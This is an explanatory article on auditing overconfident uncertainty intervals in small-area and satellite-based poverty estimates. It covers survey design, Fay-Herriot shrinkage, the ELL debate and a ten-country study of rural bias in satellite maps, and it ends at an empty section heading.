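# Auditing model overconfidence in estimates for thinly sampled groups

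## What does it mean for an estimate about a group to be overconfident?

Governments and aid agencies use poverty figures to help decide where to send money, and they want those figures for ever smaller places and narrower groups, such as one district, one city's slums, or women who head their own households. Household surveys, the usual source, include too few people from most of these groups to give a usable figure. Statistical models fill the gap with information from elsewhere. Many also give each figure an interval, which is a range with a stated chance of containing the true value.

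An estimate is overconfident when intervals of its kind contain the true value less often than their stated confidence level. If a model's 90% intervals contain the true value 62% of the time, the model is overconfident by 28 percentage points. The danger is greatest for thinly sampled groups, those with few or no survey observations, because there is little or no data to expose the error.

### What a household survey measures

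Much of the data in this field comes from the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), a programme that the United States Agency for International Development long funded. The DHS Program's *Analyzing DHS Data* describes a two-stage sample. Planners divide a country into strata, typically the urban and rural parts of each region, and within each stratum draw clusters, which are villages or neighbourhoods that the census counted as one area. Staff then list every household in the chosen clusters and draw 25 to 30 at random from each list. Planners often oversample small regions, so households have unequal chances of selection. Each household therefore gets a weight equal to the inverse of its chance of selection times the inverse of the response rate in its stratum. A household with a one-in-500 chance stands for 500 households, or a few more after the adjustment for nonresponse.

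Neighbours resemble one another, so 25 interviews in one village give less information than 25 interviews scattered over a region. The DHS Program shows the size of this effect in a practice dataset of 8,348 women in 217 clusters. In one of its four regions, an estimated 31.2% of women use modern contraception. Treating the women there as a simple random sample gives a standard error (the typical size of the error from sampling alone) of 0.97 percentage points. Allowing for the clusters leaves the estimate unchanged but raises the standard error to 3.58 points. If the second figure is right, a nominal 95% interval built from the first would contain the true rate only about 40% of the time.

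Consumption poverty, one of the two main survey measures of poverty, compares what a household eats, buys and uses with a poverty line. Many countries set their line by costing a basket of food that matches local diets and adding an allowance for other needs. The World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) set the international line at $3.00 per person per day, the rounded median of 23 national lines from low-income countries. The Bank recommends using a country's own line to target programmes within that country.

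Consumption questionnaires are long, so the DHS use an asset index instead. Interviewers record whether a household owns a television or a bicycle, what its house is made of and where its water comes from. The DHS Program's *Wealth Index Construction* describes how statisticians then combine the answers into one score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the answers that varies most between households.

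The two measures can disagree badly. Pu, Lambin and colleagues (2024), in *How poverty is measured impacts who gets classified as impoverished*, ranked 16,150 households in Ethiopia, Ghana and Uganda by the DHS index, reported spending and two other methods. Across the full sample, no two of the DHS index, spending and a ten-question poverty score had a rank correlation above 0.20. Their spending measure covered only food, transport and airtime over two weeks, which is narrower than the consumption behind a poverty line. Comparisons elsewhere have also found much closer agreement, so this result is probably near the pessimistic end. Still, *Comparing Alternative Measures of Poverty*, which compares asset indices with expenditure-based scores, concluded that nobody should use asset indices to pick out households below a consumption line. In *The Performance of a Consumption Augmented Asset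 Index in Ranking Households*, which uses data from five African countries, standard asset indices did well in towns but had more room for improvement among rural households and the extreme poor. Even a good interval around an asset score therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy about consumption.

### Why direct estimates fail for small groups

A direct estimate uses only the responses of the group it describes. For a proportion P and n interviews, its standard error is roughly

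Deft × √( P(1 − P) / n )

where Deft, the design effect, is the factor by which clustering inflates the error. In an example from ICF International's *Demographic and Health Survey Sampling and Household Listing Manual* (2012), 20% of married women use a modern contraceptive method and Deft is 1.4. With 196 interviews the 95% interval runs from 12% to 28%. Halving its width takes four times the interviews, 784. ICF International accordingly advises at least 800 completed interviews with women in every region that needs its own figures, and 1,000 or more where fertility is low. Put a single cluster of 25 women into the same formula and the interval runs from zero to 42%, which is close to no information at all.

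No national survey can afford 800 interviews in each of several hundred districts. Mexico's household income survey, for example, can support figures for the 32 states every two years, but statisticians must also publish municipal figures every five years, which the survey alone cannot supply. Many areas get no cluster, and planners sometimes leave out whole areas because of violence or because interviewers cannot reach them. Planners also cannot easily reserve interviews for groups that are not defined by place, such as pregnant women or women with secondary schooling, because the census list from which they draw clusters does not identify these women. They have to accept however many the sample happens to include.

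### Three kinds of model

A satellite model learns how images of a place relate to survey results from that place, then uses that relation to estimate results for places that were not surveyed. In *Beyond Point Predictions*, Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026) trained one on roughly 70,000 neighbourhoods in 38 African countries. The model learned to predict a neighbourhood's average household score on an asset index from 0 to 100, using a series of daylight and night-light images of the surrounding square, 6.72 km on a side. It could then estimate the score for every populated square on the continent. In a square where nobody conducted interviews, this is a synthetic estimate, a prediction that uses no survey data from the place it describes.

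Small-area estimation starts from the survey and strengthens it with a census or similar source. Tzavidis, Perfetti Villa and Chasiotis (2026), in *On the use of geospatial data in small area estimation*, give the standard household-level model as

y_ij = x_ij′β + u_i + e_ij

Here y_ij is the consumption of household j in area i (often on a transformed scale), x_ij holds characteristics that both the survey and the census record, u_i is whatever makes the area richer or poorer than those characteristics predict, and e_ij is the household's own deviation. A statistician fits the equation to the survey, simulates consumption for every household in the census many times, counts the poor in each simulation and averages the counts. The area-level alternative, the Fay-Herriot model, needs only one direct estimate per area and some area averages. It combines each area's direct estimate with a regression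 prediction and gives the prediction more weight when the direct estimate is noisier, which statisticians call shrinkage. Areas with no surveyed clusters get only the prediction.

Imputation works on individual records. An analyst takes households that reported both their consumption and some simpler facts, fits a model linking the two, and predicts consumption for households that reported only the simpler facts. In experiments on Indonesian data, *Predicting consumption poverty using non consumption indicators* found that education, assets and the pattern of consumption predicted spending best. The Poverty Probability Index, the ten-question score in the comparison by Pu and colleagues, similarly turns a household's answers into a probability that it lives below a poverty line. Survey offices also impute to repair incomplete answers, as the DHS Program does under the editing policy in its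 *About the Data*. An imputed figure for a small group is an average of predictions, so its accuracy depends on whether a relation fitted mostly to other people holds for that group.

### Intervals and coverage

The stated, or nominal, chance attached to an interval, such as 90%, describes how often many such intervals should contain the true value. A district's true poverty rate either lies between 30% and 46% or it does not, so a single case cannot show whether 90% was right. An auditor has to collect many estimates, obtain the true values and calculate coverage, which is the share of intervals that contain the true value. Estimates are calibrated when coverage matches the nominal level and overconfident when coverage is below it.

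Marginal coverage takes the share over the whole population, and group coverage takes it within one subpopulation. With w_i as the weight of case i,

marginal coverage = (sum of w_i over the cases whose interval contains the truth) / (sum of all w_i)

and group coverage is the same fraction with both sums restricted to the group. Marginal coverage is thus an average of the group coverages, each weighted by the group's share of the population, and a large group can hide a small one.

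Suppose a model produces nominal 90% intervals for 2,000 areas. The intervals contain the truth 95% of the time in 1,700 of the areas (85%) and 62% of the time in the other 300 (15%). They succeed in 1,615 and 186 areas respectively, or 1,801 in total. Marginal coverage is therefore 90% and the model passes, even though the 300 poorly covered areas account for 114 of the 199 misses. If those areas are remote and hold only 8% of the people, weighting by population raises coverage to 92%. Even if the intervals never contained the truth for a group with a tenth of the areas, perfect coverage everywhere else would still bring the total to 90%.

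Rafe and Das (2026), in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, measured such differences among 4,591 American survey respondents, divided into 12 groups by race and education. They predicted answers on a five-point scale using conformal prediction, which sets the width of each range from the model's errors on held-out data. Overall coverage was 90.5% against a target of 90%. In an average random split of the data, coverage differed by 13.5 points between the best- and worst-covered groups. A good part of that gap must be chance, because the smallest groups had only a few dozen people in each test. Averaged over 100 splits, coverage ranged from 86.7% for Black college graduates, a figure based on 151 people, to 92.3% for the best-covered group. *Predicting Current Outcomes From Historical Survey Data With Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2026), a study of cholesterol levels,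 also found that coverage varied widely between groups because the subgroups were small.

Pettersson and colleagues, who used conformal prediction for their satellite map, also caution that their 90% coverage guarantee may fail for particular subgroups. It holds on average across neighbourhoods, provided new neighbourhoods resemble the ones used to set the interval widths.

### Wrong centre, narrow width

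Intervals can miss the true value because they are too narrow or because they are centred in the wrong place. Suppose a model reports a standard error of 5 points for each district's poverty rate, so its 90% interval is the estimate plus or minus 8.2 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, either fault could lower coverage to 62%. This would happen if the errors averaged zero but had a standard deviation of 9.4 points, nearly double the reported figure, or if their standard deviation was 5 points but the estimates were 6.7 points too low on average.

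An auditor can tell which fault is present from the direction of the misses. In the first case the truth falls above the interval about as often as below it, while in the second it is above the interval in practically every miss. Widening the intervals fully repairs the first fault. In the second case, widening them to plus or minus 13 points would bring coverage back to 90%, but every district's poverty estimate would still be 6.7 points too low, so the change would not help a programme that ranks districts by the central figure.

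Both faults occur in practice. The contraception estimate that ignored clustering had the right centre, but its interval was about a quarter as wide as it should have been. Tzavidis and colleagues found a wrong centre in Mozambique when they used the 2007 census instead of the 2017 one in a household-level model. Housing and energy use had changed between the two censuses, and the model underestimated consumption in some areas, mostly urban, and so overstated poverty there.

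Researchers usually judge these models by R-squared or rank correlation, neither of which can detect overconfidence. The simplest reason is that neither measure uses the estimates' intervals. If two teams published identical estimates, one with a margin of error of 3 points and the other with 15, both would have the same R-squared and rank correlation.

R-squared is one minus the ratio of the squared prediction errors to the squared deviations from the overall mean, so it measures accuracy relative to guessing the average everywhere. At 0.75, a typical error is still half the standard deviation of the outcome. Pettersson and colleagues reached 0.75, near the top of the range in their field, but their median 90% interval was 28.7 points wide on the 100-point scale. Placed around the average score, an interval that wide stretches from homes with basic floors and few durable goods to homes with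 a television and a refrigerator. Rank correlation depends only on order, so adding ten points to every district's estimated poverty rate would not change it, although most of the intervals may then miss the true rates. In Mozambique, the rank correlation with direct estimates fell when the old census was added, but it took a comparison of the levels to show that the errors ran in one direction.

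Good coverage does not require an accurate model. One predictor that Rafe and Das tested ignored every fact about the respondent and used only the overall frequency of each answer. It covered 91.0% of respondents, but its ranges were wider, including 3.7 of the five possible answers on average, compared with 3.2 for their best model.

### Who relies on these figures

The World Bank has used small-area estimation to map poverty for more than two decades, and the US Census Bureau's small-area estimates help allocate federal money to school districts. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a machine-learning map informed cash transfers in Nigeria. However, *Small Area Estimation for Poverty Mapping*, the World Bank's guidelines for practitioners, reports that such methods lacked an accurate estimate of their own noise.

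*Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes Novissi, an emergency programme that Togo's government launched in April 2020 to pay people roughly US$10 every two weeks through their mobile phones. Togo had no social registry, its 2011 census did not record household wealth or poverty, and recent living-standards surveys had reached only a small fraction of households. *Programmes for pathology*, a review of health systems in poorer countries, reports that the government and the World Bank used deep learning to identify the 100 poorest cantons, surveyed 10,000 people by phone, and then predicted consumption for 70% of the population. An error far smaller than the model's uncertainty can change whether a canton ranks 100th or 101st on such a list. *Can better poverty prediction lead to better social protection?* (Pritadrajati,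 2026) adds that predictive accuracy is a poor measure of better targeting, partly because it does not fully account for households missing from the data.

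## Why does reported uncertainty fall short where data are thin?

A model's interval accounts only for the errors that its assumptions include. In a well-surveyed district those assumptions matter little, because the district's own interviews largely determine both the estimate and its margin of error. In a district with no interviews, both are based on data from other districts, and the interval is right only if the model's errors in this district resemble its errors in the others. A lack of data would do no harm if models reported wide enough intervals, but several ordinary steps in sampling and modelling produce intervals that are too narrow, or wrongly centred, for groups that surveys barely reach, although they work on average.

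### Where surveys do not go

According to *Small Area Estimation of Health Outcomes* (2020), nearly all household surveys select clusters with probability proportional to size, where size is the number of households the census recorded in the cluster. If interviewers then visit the same number of households in every cluster, each household in a stratum has about the same chance of selection. This is efficient for national figures but leaves sparsely populated places with few clusters or none. If planners draw one cluster for every 5,000 households, a remote subdistrict of 2,000 households has at best a 40% chance of getting one.

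*Small Area Estimation with Geospatial Data* (Merfeld, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a primer for the UN Statistical Commission, describes thin sampling in Malawi. The country has 420 traditional authorities, the level below the district. Its 2019 living-standards survey interviewed nobody in 121 of them, and the median in the rest was 32 households. At a poverty rate of 50%, a sample of 32 households gives a standard error of about 9 percentage points, even before allowing for clustering.

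Survey planners oversample towns in less urbanised regions, where a proportional sample would include too few urban interviews. *Design- and Model-Based Approaches to Small-Area Estimation* (2019) reports that they did so in most of Kenya's 47 counties. Survey weights correct for this in a direct estimate, but a model that ignores the urban-rural design will produce estimates biased towards urban conditions. *Modeling Urban/Rural Fractions in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (2022) reports that two large producers of subnational health and population estimates, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation and WorldPop, do not adjust for the design. The bias grows with the degree of oversampling and with the difference between urban and rural conditions.

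The supply of survey data has also become less secure. In early 2025 the US government cancelled ICF's contract to run the DHS, which was worth about $237 million and due to last until 2029. In *Written evidence* to a British parliamentary committee, Abdel Ghany (2026) counted about 60 affected surveys, including surveys already in progress for 25 countries. In July 2025 the Gates Foundation (2025) committed $39.4 million over 35 months, and Bloomberg Philanthropies added $4 million. The money keeps existing data available and pays to finish interrupted surveys in fewer than 15 priority countries. By May 2026, 15 surveys were under way and the programme had released six new datasets in six months, according to PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026). But the Gates grant ends in 2028 with no successor in place, and a UN task force does not plan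 to report on long-term options until March 2027. Jerving (2026) reports in *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut* that some countries have delayed their surveys.

Other surveys have lost money too. The Task Force on Sustainable Demographic and Health Statistics through Surveys' *A Rapid Assessment of Impact and Resilience on National Statistical Systems* (2025) found that 45 of 65 statistical offices had faced funding cuts since January 2025, including all 11 that replied from low-income countries. The cuts affected 181 surveys, of which about one in six were cancelled and three in ten delayed. Only about half of the offices approached replied, so the shares may differ among those that did not. India's latest survey was exceptionally large. *Lessons from one of the world's largest health surveys* (Ray, 2026) reports that it covered nearly 679,000 households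 in 715 districts, or about 950 per district. Where a survey does not take place, modellers must rely on older data or data from other countries, and their software will still produce uncertainty intervals.

### Shrinkage towards a prediction

Robert Fay and Roger Herriot published their model in 1979 to estimate average income in small places in the United States. *Area-level Models for Small Area Estimation*, a chapter of the World Bank's guidelines, sets it out in two equations:

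true rate = x′β + u

direct estimate = true rate + e

Here x′β is the regression prediction from the area's characteristics, u is the area effect (whatever makes the area differ from that prediction) and e is sampling error. The area effects have variance σ_u², which the model takes to be the same everywhere. The sampling variance ψ differs by area and is large where interviews are few. The Fay-Herriot estimate is then

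estimate = γ × direct estimate + (1 − γ) × x′β, with γ = σ_u² / (σ_u² + ψ)

Suppose a model predicts a poverty rate of 35% for a district, the area effects have a standard deviation of 10 points, and a handful of interviews give a direct estimate of 60% with a standard error of 15 points. The weight γ on the direct estimate is 100 / (100 + 225), or 0.31, so the combined estimate is about 43%. If the model is right, the standard error of this estimate is the square root of γψ, where ψ is the sampling variance of 225. That gives 8.3 points and a 95% interval from 26% to 59%, compared with 31% to 89% for the direct estimate. The model's interval is narrower because the model assumes that districts rarely lie far from their predictions.

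The calculation also treats the sampling variance ψ as known, but statisticians usually have to estimate it from the same few households. If every household interviewed in an area happens to be poor, the estimated variance is zero, and the formula would then put all the weight on the direct estimate and report no error. Analysts have to substitute a variance from another method there, and the reported error usually leaves out the uncertainty this adds.

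### Coverage across areas and coverage for one area

Even if every assumption holds, a 95% interval from this model does not contain the truth 95% of the time in each district. The figure is an average over many districts, whose area effects the model treats as random draws. Coverage for a fixed area is a different quantity. It is the share of intervals that would contain the area's true rate if statisticians repeated the survey many times while the rate stayed the same. In the example, with the prediction held at 35%, it depends heavily on what the true rate is:

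| True poverty rate | Average estimate over repeated surveys | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 35% | over 99% |
| 45% | 38% | 98% |
| 55% | 41% | 70% |
| 60% | 43% | 41% |
| 65% | 44% | 17% |

If the model is right, districts as far from their predictions as those in the last two rows are rare, and the many districts close to their predictions bring average coverage up to 95%. The contrast is starker for a district with no interviews, where the interval is 35% plus or minus 19.6 points, or 15% to 55%, in practically every repetition. It always contains a true rate of 50% and never contains one of 60%.

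*Optimal Conformal Prediction for Small Areas* (Bersson and Hoff, 2022) describes the same pattern for intervals that predict the next observation in an area. Average coverage over areas is correct, but coverage is above the target for an area at the overall mean and falls to zero as the area's mean moves away from the overall mean. Statisticians knowingly accept this. *Unit-level Models for Small Area Estimation*, another of the World Bank chapters, describes household-level models as giving up unbiasedness over repeated samples in return for a lower mean squared error.

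Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on the user. A ministry that spreads a budget over 400 districts can reasonably use intervals that are reliable on average. That is not enough for an official responsible for one unusual district, because good intervals elsewhere don't make that district's interval more reliable. Average reliability also gives little assurance about a thinly sampled group whose members are all unusual in the same way.

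### One error variance for everyone

The Fay-Herriot model uses a single standard deviation of area effects, σ_u, for all areas, and analysts can estimate it only from areas with survey data. Area effects may well be larger in one group than in the rest, for example because the predictors are less informative there. Night-time light can distinguish bright towns from dim ones but is of little use for telling unlit villages apart.

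Suppose the area effects in a thinly sampled group have a standard deviation of 15 points, but the model uses 10. A synthetic estimate with a 95% interval of plus or minus 19.6 points then contains the truth in about 81% of the group's areas. Coverage across all areas can still be 95%. This happens if the group makes up 15% of areas and the standard deviation in the other 85% is 8.8 points, because the pooled standard deviation is then 10 and coverage in the larger group is 97%.

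Thin data make it hard to estimate a separate variance for the group, which would be the obvious remedy. With five surveyed areas, the estimated standard deviation is uncertain by about a third of its value even if the five true rates are known exactly. Analysts therefore pool the group with the majority, so the majority's data determine the width of the intervals.

### The dispute over area effects

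For more than 15 years the World Bank's default method for poverty maps was ELL, which Chris Elbers, Jean Lanjouw and Peter Lanjouw published in 2003. It uses a household-level equation with random errors for households and clusters but none for whole areas. Because an area can contain hundreds of clusters, these errors largely cancel in the area's average, so the reported precision was high. In Kenya the relative standard error of the poverty rate was about a quarter for areas of 10,000 people and around a tenth for areas of 100,000.

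Tarozzi and Deaton (2009), in *Using Census and Survey Data to Estimate Poverty and Inequality*, argued that the reported uncertainty of small-area poverty estimates is right only if households in an area share nothing that affects their consumption beyond what the predictors capture. This condition, which they called area homogeneity, requires households with the same recorded characteristics to have the same distribution of consumption in the small area as in the larger region that supplied the equation for predicting consumption. They expected it to fail often. For example, the return to schooling depends on the local labour market, and owning a television is a weaker sign of wealth in a village without a signal.

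The consequence for the interval follows from how errors average. In an area with C clusters, the variance of the error in average consumption is roughly

σ_a² + σ_c² / C

where σ_a is the standard deviation of the area effect and σ_c that of the cluster effect. (Household-level error is negligible in an area of this size.) The cluster term shrinks as C grows but the area term does not. Take σ_c as 20% of consumption, σ_a as only 5%, and C as 100. The true standard error is 5.4%. A model with cluster effects alone counts the area effect as extra cluster variation, divides everything by 100 and reports 2.1%. Its 95% intervals contain the truth in about 55% of areas. A local effect too small to notice in the survey can thus ruin the interval, and the damage is worst for large areas, where the reported error is smallest. When Tarozzi and Deaton tested the approach on Mexican census data, coverage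 was often far from the nominal level.

Defenders of ELL could point out that analysts supplement household characteristics with local averages from the census, such as a village's mean schooling, which absorb part of what neighbours share. *Brazil within Brazil* (Elbers, Lanjouw and Leite, 2008) supported this case with a test on the state of Minas Gerais, finding estimates close to the true values and adequate intervals, but only after careful control for community-level factors. The two sides therefore disagree less about the mathematics than about how much of the area effect local averages remove. That will vary between countries, and an analyst with only a few surveyed areas from a group has little way to measure it.

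Practice has since moved towards Tarozzi and Deaton's position. The World Bank now recommends the empirical best method, which Isabel Molina and J. N. K. Rao published in 2010. The method usually includes an area effect, which it estimates for areas the survey reached. For other areas, it allows for the variance of that effect. This corrects the omission, although the variance is still estimated from areas with data.

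### The pull towards the average

Machine-learning models, including those that use satellite images, usually learn by minimising the average squared error of their predictions. The best prediction by that measure is the mean outcome among all places with the same predictors. Two villages whose images are alike therefore get the same score, even if one is much poorer. As a result, predictions vary less than actual wealth, overstating the wealth of the poorest places and understating that of the richest.

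The size of the effect follows from R-squared. For a well-fitted model, a place whose true score lies a distance d from the overall mean gets a prediction that is, on average, only R² × d from it. At an R-squared of 0.75, which Pettersson and colleagues reached, places two standard deviations below the mean get predictions that average 1.5 standard deviations below it, so they look half a standard deviation richer than they are. If scores and errors follow bell curves, a 90% interval of constant width covers 94% of places with average wealth, 77% of places two standard deviations below the mean and 57% of places three below. When the interval misses one of these poorer places, the true score nearly always lies below it.

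The map makes the very poorest villages look too rich, and correcting the model's overall bias will not fix this because the errors already average zero. Among places with the same predicted score, 90% of the intervals do contain the true value, so a programme that selects villages using the map will get a sound estimate of how poor they are. How much the map understates poverty in a thinly sampled group depends on how many of its members are poor in ways the predictors miss. Shrinkage in the Fay-Herriot model pushes estimates in the same direction, as when it reduced a direct estimate of 60% to 43%.

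### Relationships that do not carry over

All these calculations assume that the prediction is right on average for the group. For a synthetic estimate, Merfeld and colleagues state that the relationship between predictors and outcome must be similar in areas with and without survey data. Nobody can check this directly in an area without data. The areas that surveys miss are also not a random selection, since they tend to be small, remote or unsafe. Herders may hold their wealth in cattle, which their roofs and the lights around them don't reveal, so a model trained on farming villages could rate them as poorer than they are. The same model could overestimate wealth in an area where conflict has cut off trade.

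The usual ways of calculating an interval cannot account for errors in the model's assumed relationships. In a parametric bootstrap, a common method for household-level models, the analyst generates artificial populations from the fitted model, draws a sample from each, re-estimates the poverty rates and records the errors. This measures how wrong the estimates would be if the model were true. If the model has a relationship wrong, every artificial population contains the same mistake, so it adds nothing to the reported error.

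*Poverty Mapping in Off-Census Years*, another chapter of the guidelines, shows how serious this can be for models that predict each household's consumption from area averages alone. In one simulation the estimated poverty rates were too high with a poverty line of 13 and too low in every area with a line of 28, so an analyst could not have known the direction of the bias in advance. The bootstrap error reported for such estimates can still be small. The chapter cites a 2006 warning by Banerjee and colleagues that the World Bank's maps came with statements of precision that might be "seriously misleading". It concludes that publishing no map is better than publishing one whose precision is overstated.

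Machine-learning methods avoid some of these assumptions, but Merfeld and colleagues report no consensus on how to estimate the methods' uncertainty. In the World Bank chapter's simulations on Mexican data, gradient boosting, a popular method that builds a prediction from many small decision trees, gave unbiased poverty rates. When the chapter was written, however, no software could estimate the method's error.

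In the district example, suppose the group's poverty rates have a standard deviation of 15 points instead of 10 and are also 10 points higher on average than the model predicts. The interval from 15% to 55% then contains the true rate in about 71% of the group's areas, down from 81%. The true rate is above the interval in 26% of areas and below it in 2%. An interval still centred on 35% would have to run from zero to 70% to contain the true rate in 95% of areas.

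## How far can satellite poverty maps be trusted for rural areas and the poorest places?

Satellite poverty maps separate the richer parts of a country from the poorer ones fairly well, largely because towns and villages look different from above. They are worse at ranking places within rural or within urban areas, and they tend to make poor and rural places look better off than they are. Researchers have measured these errors in many countries, but they have done much less to check whether the intervals around the estimates are wide enough for rural areas or the poorest places.

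### A test in ten countries

Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, compared satellite predictions with survey data from ten countries. In Colombia, Honduras, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru and the Philippines they used the average DHS asset score of each cluster. In Mexico they built a similar score for each municipality, and in the United States they used average household income in 2,331 areas. In India they used consumption per person in villages and towns, but these figures are themselves small-area estimates, so the Indian test compares one model with another.

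The satellite images dated from 2019 and came in tiles about a kilometre across. Software converted each tile into 4,000 numbers that capture its colours and textures, and the researchers averaged these numbers over each place. They then fitted a linear regression, with a penalty on large coefficients, to a random three quarters of the places in a country and predicted wealth in the remaining quarter. They repeated this 100 times with new random splits.

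Across each whole country, the rank correlation between predicted and surveyed wealth was between 0.71 and 0.83. It was 0.51 to 0.74 among urban places alone and 0.40 to 0.82 among rural places alone. In every country, the correlation in at least one of these two groups was more than 0.09 lower than the national figure. Predictions were more accurate among rural places than urban ones in seven countries, and less accurate in Colombia, Peru and the United States.

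Part of the drop in rank correlation among villages is unavoidable, because wealth usually varies less among villages than across a whole country, and errors of the same size disturb the ranking more. So a low rank correlation among villages doesn't prove that the errors there are larger. The surveys also add error, because a cluster's average comes from a few dozen households at most. The DHS also shifts the published location of each cluster by up to 2 km in towns and 5 km in the countryside, so the image data for a village describe a wide area around it, which makes any model look somewhat worse than it is.

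### Telling towns from villages

Aiken and colleagues argue that much of the maps' national accuracy comes from telling towns apart from countryside. The image data separated the two clearly even before the researchers fitted a wealth model. In some countries, a model trained only to predict whether a place was urban ranked places by wealth nearly as well as the wealth model did. In Honduras, its rank correlation with wealth was 0.75, compared with 0.82 for the wealth model.

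This explanation fits some countries much better than others. An urban-rural label alone explains a share of the variation in wealth equal to the square of its correlation with wealth. The table compares that share with the satellite model's share, using the correlations that Aiken and colleagues report. The last two columns give the percentage of places in the poorest fifth that are rural, first in the survey data and then in the satellite model's estimates.

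| Country | Variation explained by urban-rural label | Variation explained by satellite model | Rural share of poorest fifth, survey | Rural share of poorest fifth, satellite model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | 59% | 70% | 88.9% | 84.7% |
| Peru | 59% | 69% | 97.4% | 92.4% |
| Honduras | 58% | 66% | 99.7% | 96.3% |
| Indonesia | 52% | 58% | 97.8% | 96.5% |
| Kenya | 35% | 58% | 90.9% | 87.6% |
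| Nigeria | 32% | 65% | 93.1% | 90.7% |
| Philippines | 28% | 47% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| Mexico | 26% | 66% | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| India | 12% | 52% | over 99.9% | 99.3% |
| United States | 8% | 49% | 50.0% | 52.1% |

In Honduras, the urban/rural label explains 58% of the variation in wealth and the satellite model explains 66%, so the images account for only about a fifth of the differences that remain within towns and within the countryside. The model for Mexico also explains 66%, but there the images account for more than half of the remaining differences. In India and the United States, the label explains so little that the models must be detecting other signs of wealth. An agency that wants to rank villages within one region therefore has to test the map on villages in that country.

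### Errors in level and errors in rank

Across the ten countries, the models underestimated wealth in urban areas and overestimated it in rural areas. Rural places are poorer, so this is the same pull towards the average.

A recalibration test by Aiken and colleagues gives an idea of the size of this bias. They added one constant to all urban predictions and another to all rural ones, so that each group's average matched the surveys. This raised R-squared by at most 0.02. Because they had scaled wealth to a variance of one, an improvement of 0.02 corresponds to a bias of about 0.14 standard deviations in a typical place, compared with typical model errors of 0.55 to 0.73. A shift of 0.14 would lower the coverage of a 90% interval with the right width only to about 89%. The true bias may be a little larger, because the researchers estimated the constants from the training places. In a country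 like Colombia, where few clusters are rural, the rural group would have more than its share of the bias.

The average bias between town and countryside is therefore too small to affect an interval much. Bias matters more for the poorest villages, because estimates are pulled more strongly towards the average for places further from it.

The models' errors in ranking places by wealth did not match their errors in estimating wealth levels. The models ranked rural areas as too wealthy in Colombia, India, Kenya, Mexico and Peru, and as too poor in Nigeria, the Philippines and the United States. The difference was not significant in Honduras or Indonesia. A model can overstate rural wealth and still rank villages too low if it overstates the wealth of poor urban neighbourhoods by more.

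To find out how much of this was ordinary noise, Aiken and colleagues added random errors to the surveyed wealth figures, with the same average size as the model's errors, and ranked the places again. Random errors make poor places look richer than they are, because a place near the bottom of the ranking can move up further than it can move down. In most countries the satellite model also ranked rural areas too high, but by less than the noisy figures did. In the Philippines and the United States it ranked them too low, so noise cannot explain its errors there.

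### Who the simulated programmes missed

Aiken and colleagues then simulated aid programmes that chose the 20% of places the model rated poorest. In nationwide programmes, 54% to 71% of the chosen places were truly among the poorest 20%. The range was 38% to 73% for programmes covering only rural areas and 46% to 65% for those covering only urban areas. Choosing at random would achieve 20%. Because each programme chose as many places as there were in the poorest 20%, these percentages are also the shares of the poorest places that the programmes reached.

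In eight countries, rural areas got too few places, by 1 to 5 percentage points, while in the Philippines and the United States they got 2 to 3 points too many. These differences can be large relative to the smaller group's share. In the Philippines, urban areas should have had 9.7% of the places but got 6.4%, about a third less. In Peru, the urban share nearly tripled, from 2.6% to 7.6%, at the expense of rural areas.

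Nigeria shows why an auditor should look at the cutoff for aid. The model ranked rural areas there as too poor on average, which should have favoured them, but the simulated programme gave them 2.4 points too little. The average covers all rural places, while only those near the bottom of the ranking affect who gets aid.

Aiken and colleagues attribute these patterns to two opposing forces. The pull towards the average hides rural poverty, while reliance on signs of urbanisation hides urban poverty, because a poor neighbourhood in a town looks like the rest of the town. They tested the second force by checking whether rural areas got more aid in random splits of the data where predicted wealth followed predicted urbanisation more closely. The correlation was 0.47 in the United States but below 0.2 in every other country, including the Philippines. The corresponding correlation for the first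 force was strongest in Kenya, at -0.31, and no stronger than -0.13 elsewhere. Random splits of one dataset differ only by chance, so this check could easily miss a real effect, but the results make the two-force explanation plausible without demonstrating it.

### Two attempts at recalibration

Matching each group's average to the surveys, as described above, often brought the simulated allocations closer to the right ones. But it always moved aid towards rural areas, so it could worsen the allocations in the Philippines and the United States, where rural areas already received too much. In Mexico it caused too many rural places to be selected for aid, which had not happened with the original predictions.

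The second method set separate cutoffs for urban and rural places, so that each group received the share of aid implied by the training surveys. The allocations were statistically indistinguishable from the correct ones in all ten countries. Aiken and colleagues note that this was expected, because random splitting gave the training and test places the same mix of wealth.

Both methods need a reliable urban or rural label for every place on the map. When the researchers used labels predicted from the satellite images instead, neither method helped in most countries, probably because those labels added little information to the wealth predictions. Adding a constant to every rural prediction also leaves the ranking of villages unchanged, so a programme limited to rural areas would choose the same villages with or without the correction.

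### Places that surveys did not reach

With random splits, a test village may be a short drive from several training villages and share their soil, roads and markets. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (2026), which compares a map of Sri Lanka with a census index for 13,985 small divisions, warns that random splits may therefore overstate how well a model will do in new areas. The usual remedy is to hold out whole blocks of neighbouring places. Aiken and colleagues preferred random splits because these are more consistent across countries and closer to how they expect agencies to use the maps, which is to fill gaps between surveyed places. Their choice is reasonable for that use, but their results are probably too favourable for a district that interviewers skipped because of fighting.

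Ru, Tennant and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial heterogeneity in machine learning-based poverty mapping*, extended models into areas of East Africa without surveys. The models overestimated welfare in poor regions, in rural areas and in places that depend on a single economic sector, and tended to underestimate it in richer, more urban and more diversified economies. These errors run in the same direction as the errors in level that Aiken and colleagues found, but they occur in places with no survey data to reveal them.

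Ru and colleagues also tested spatial methods, which take account of location and can allow the link between predictors and welfare to differ from place to place. For example, a roof or a road may indicate different things about wealth in a herding area and a farming area. These methods improved overall accuracy, but only marginally in the areas where the models had done worst, and the biases remained. A likely reason is that estimating a local relationship requires local data, which thinly sampled areas lack. Ru and colleagues conclude that the field needs more representative training data and better satellite indicators of rural poverty.

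### Intervals across 38 African countries

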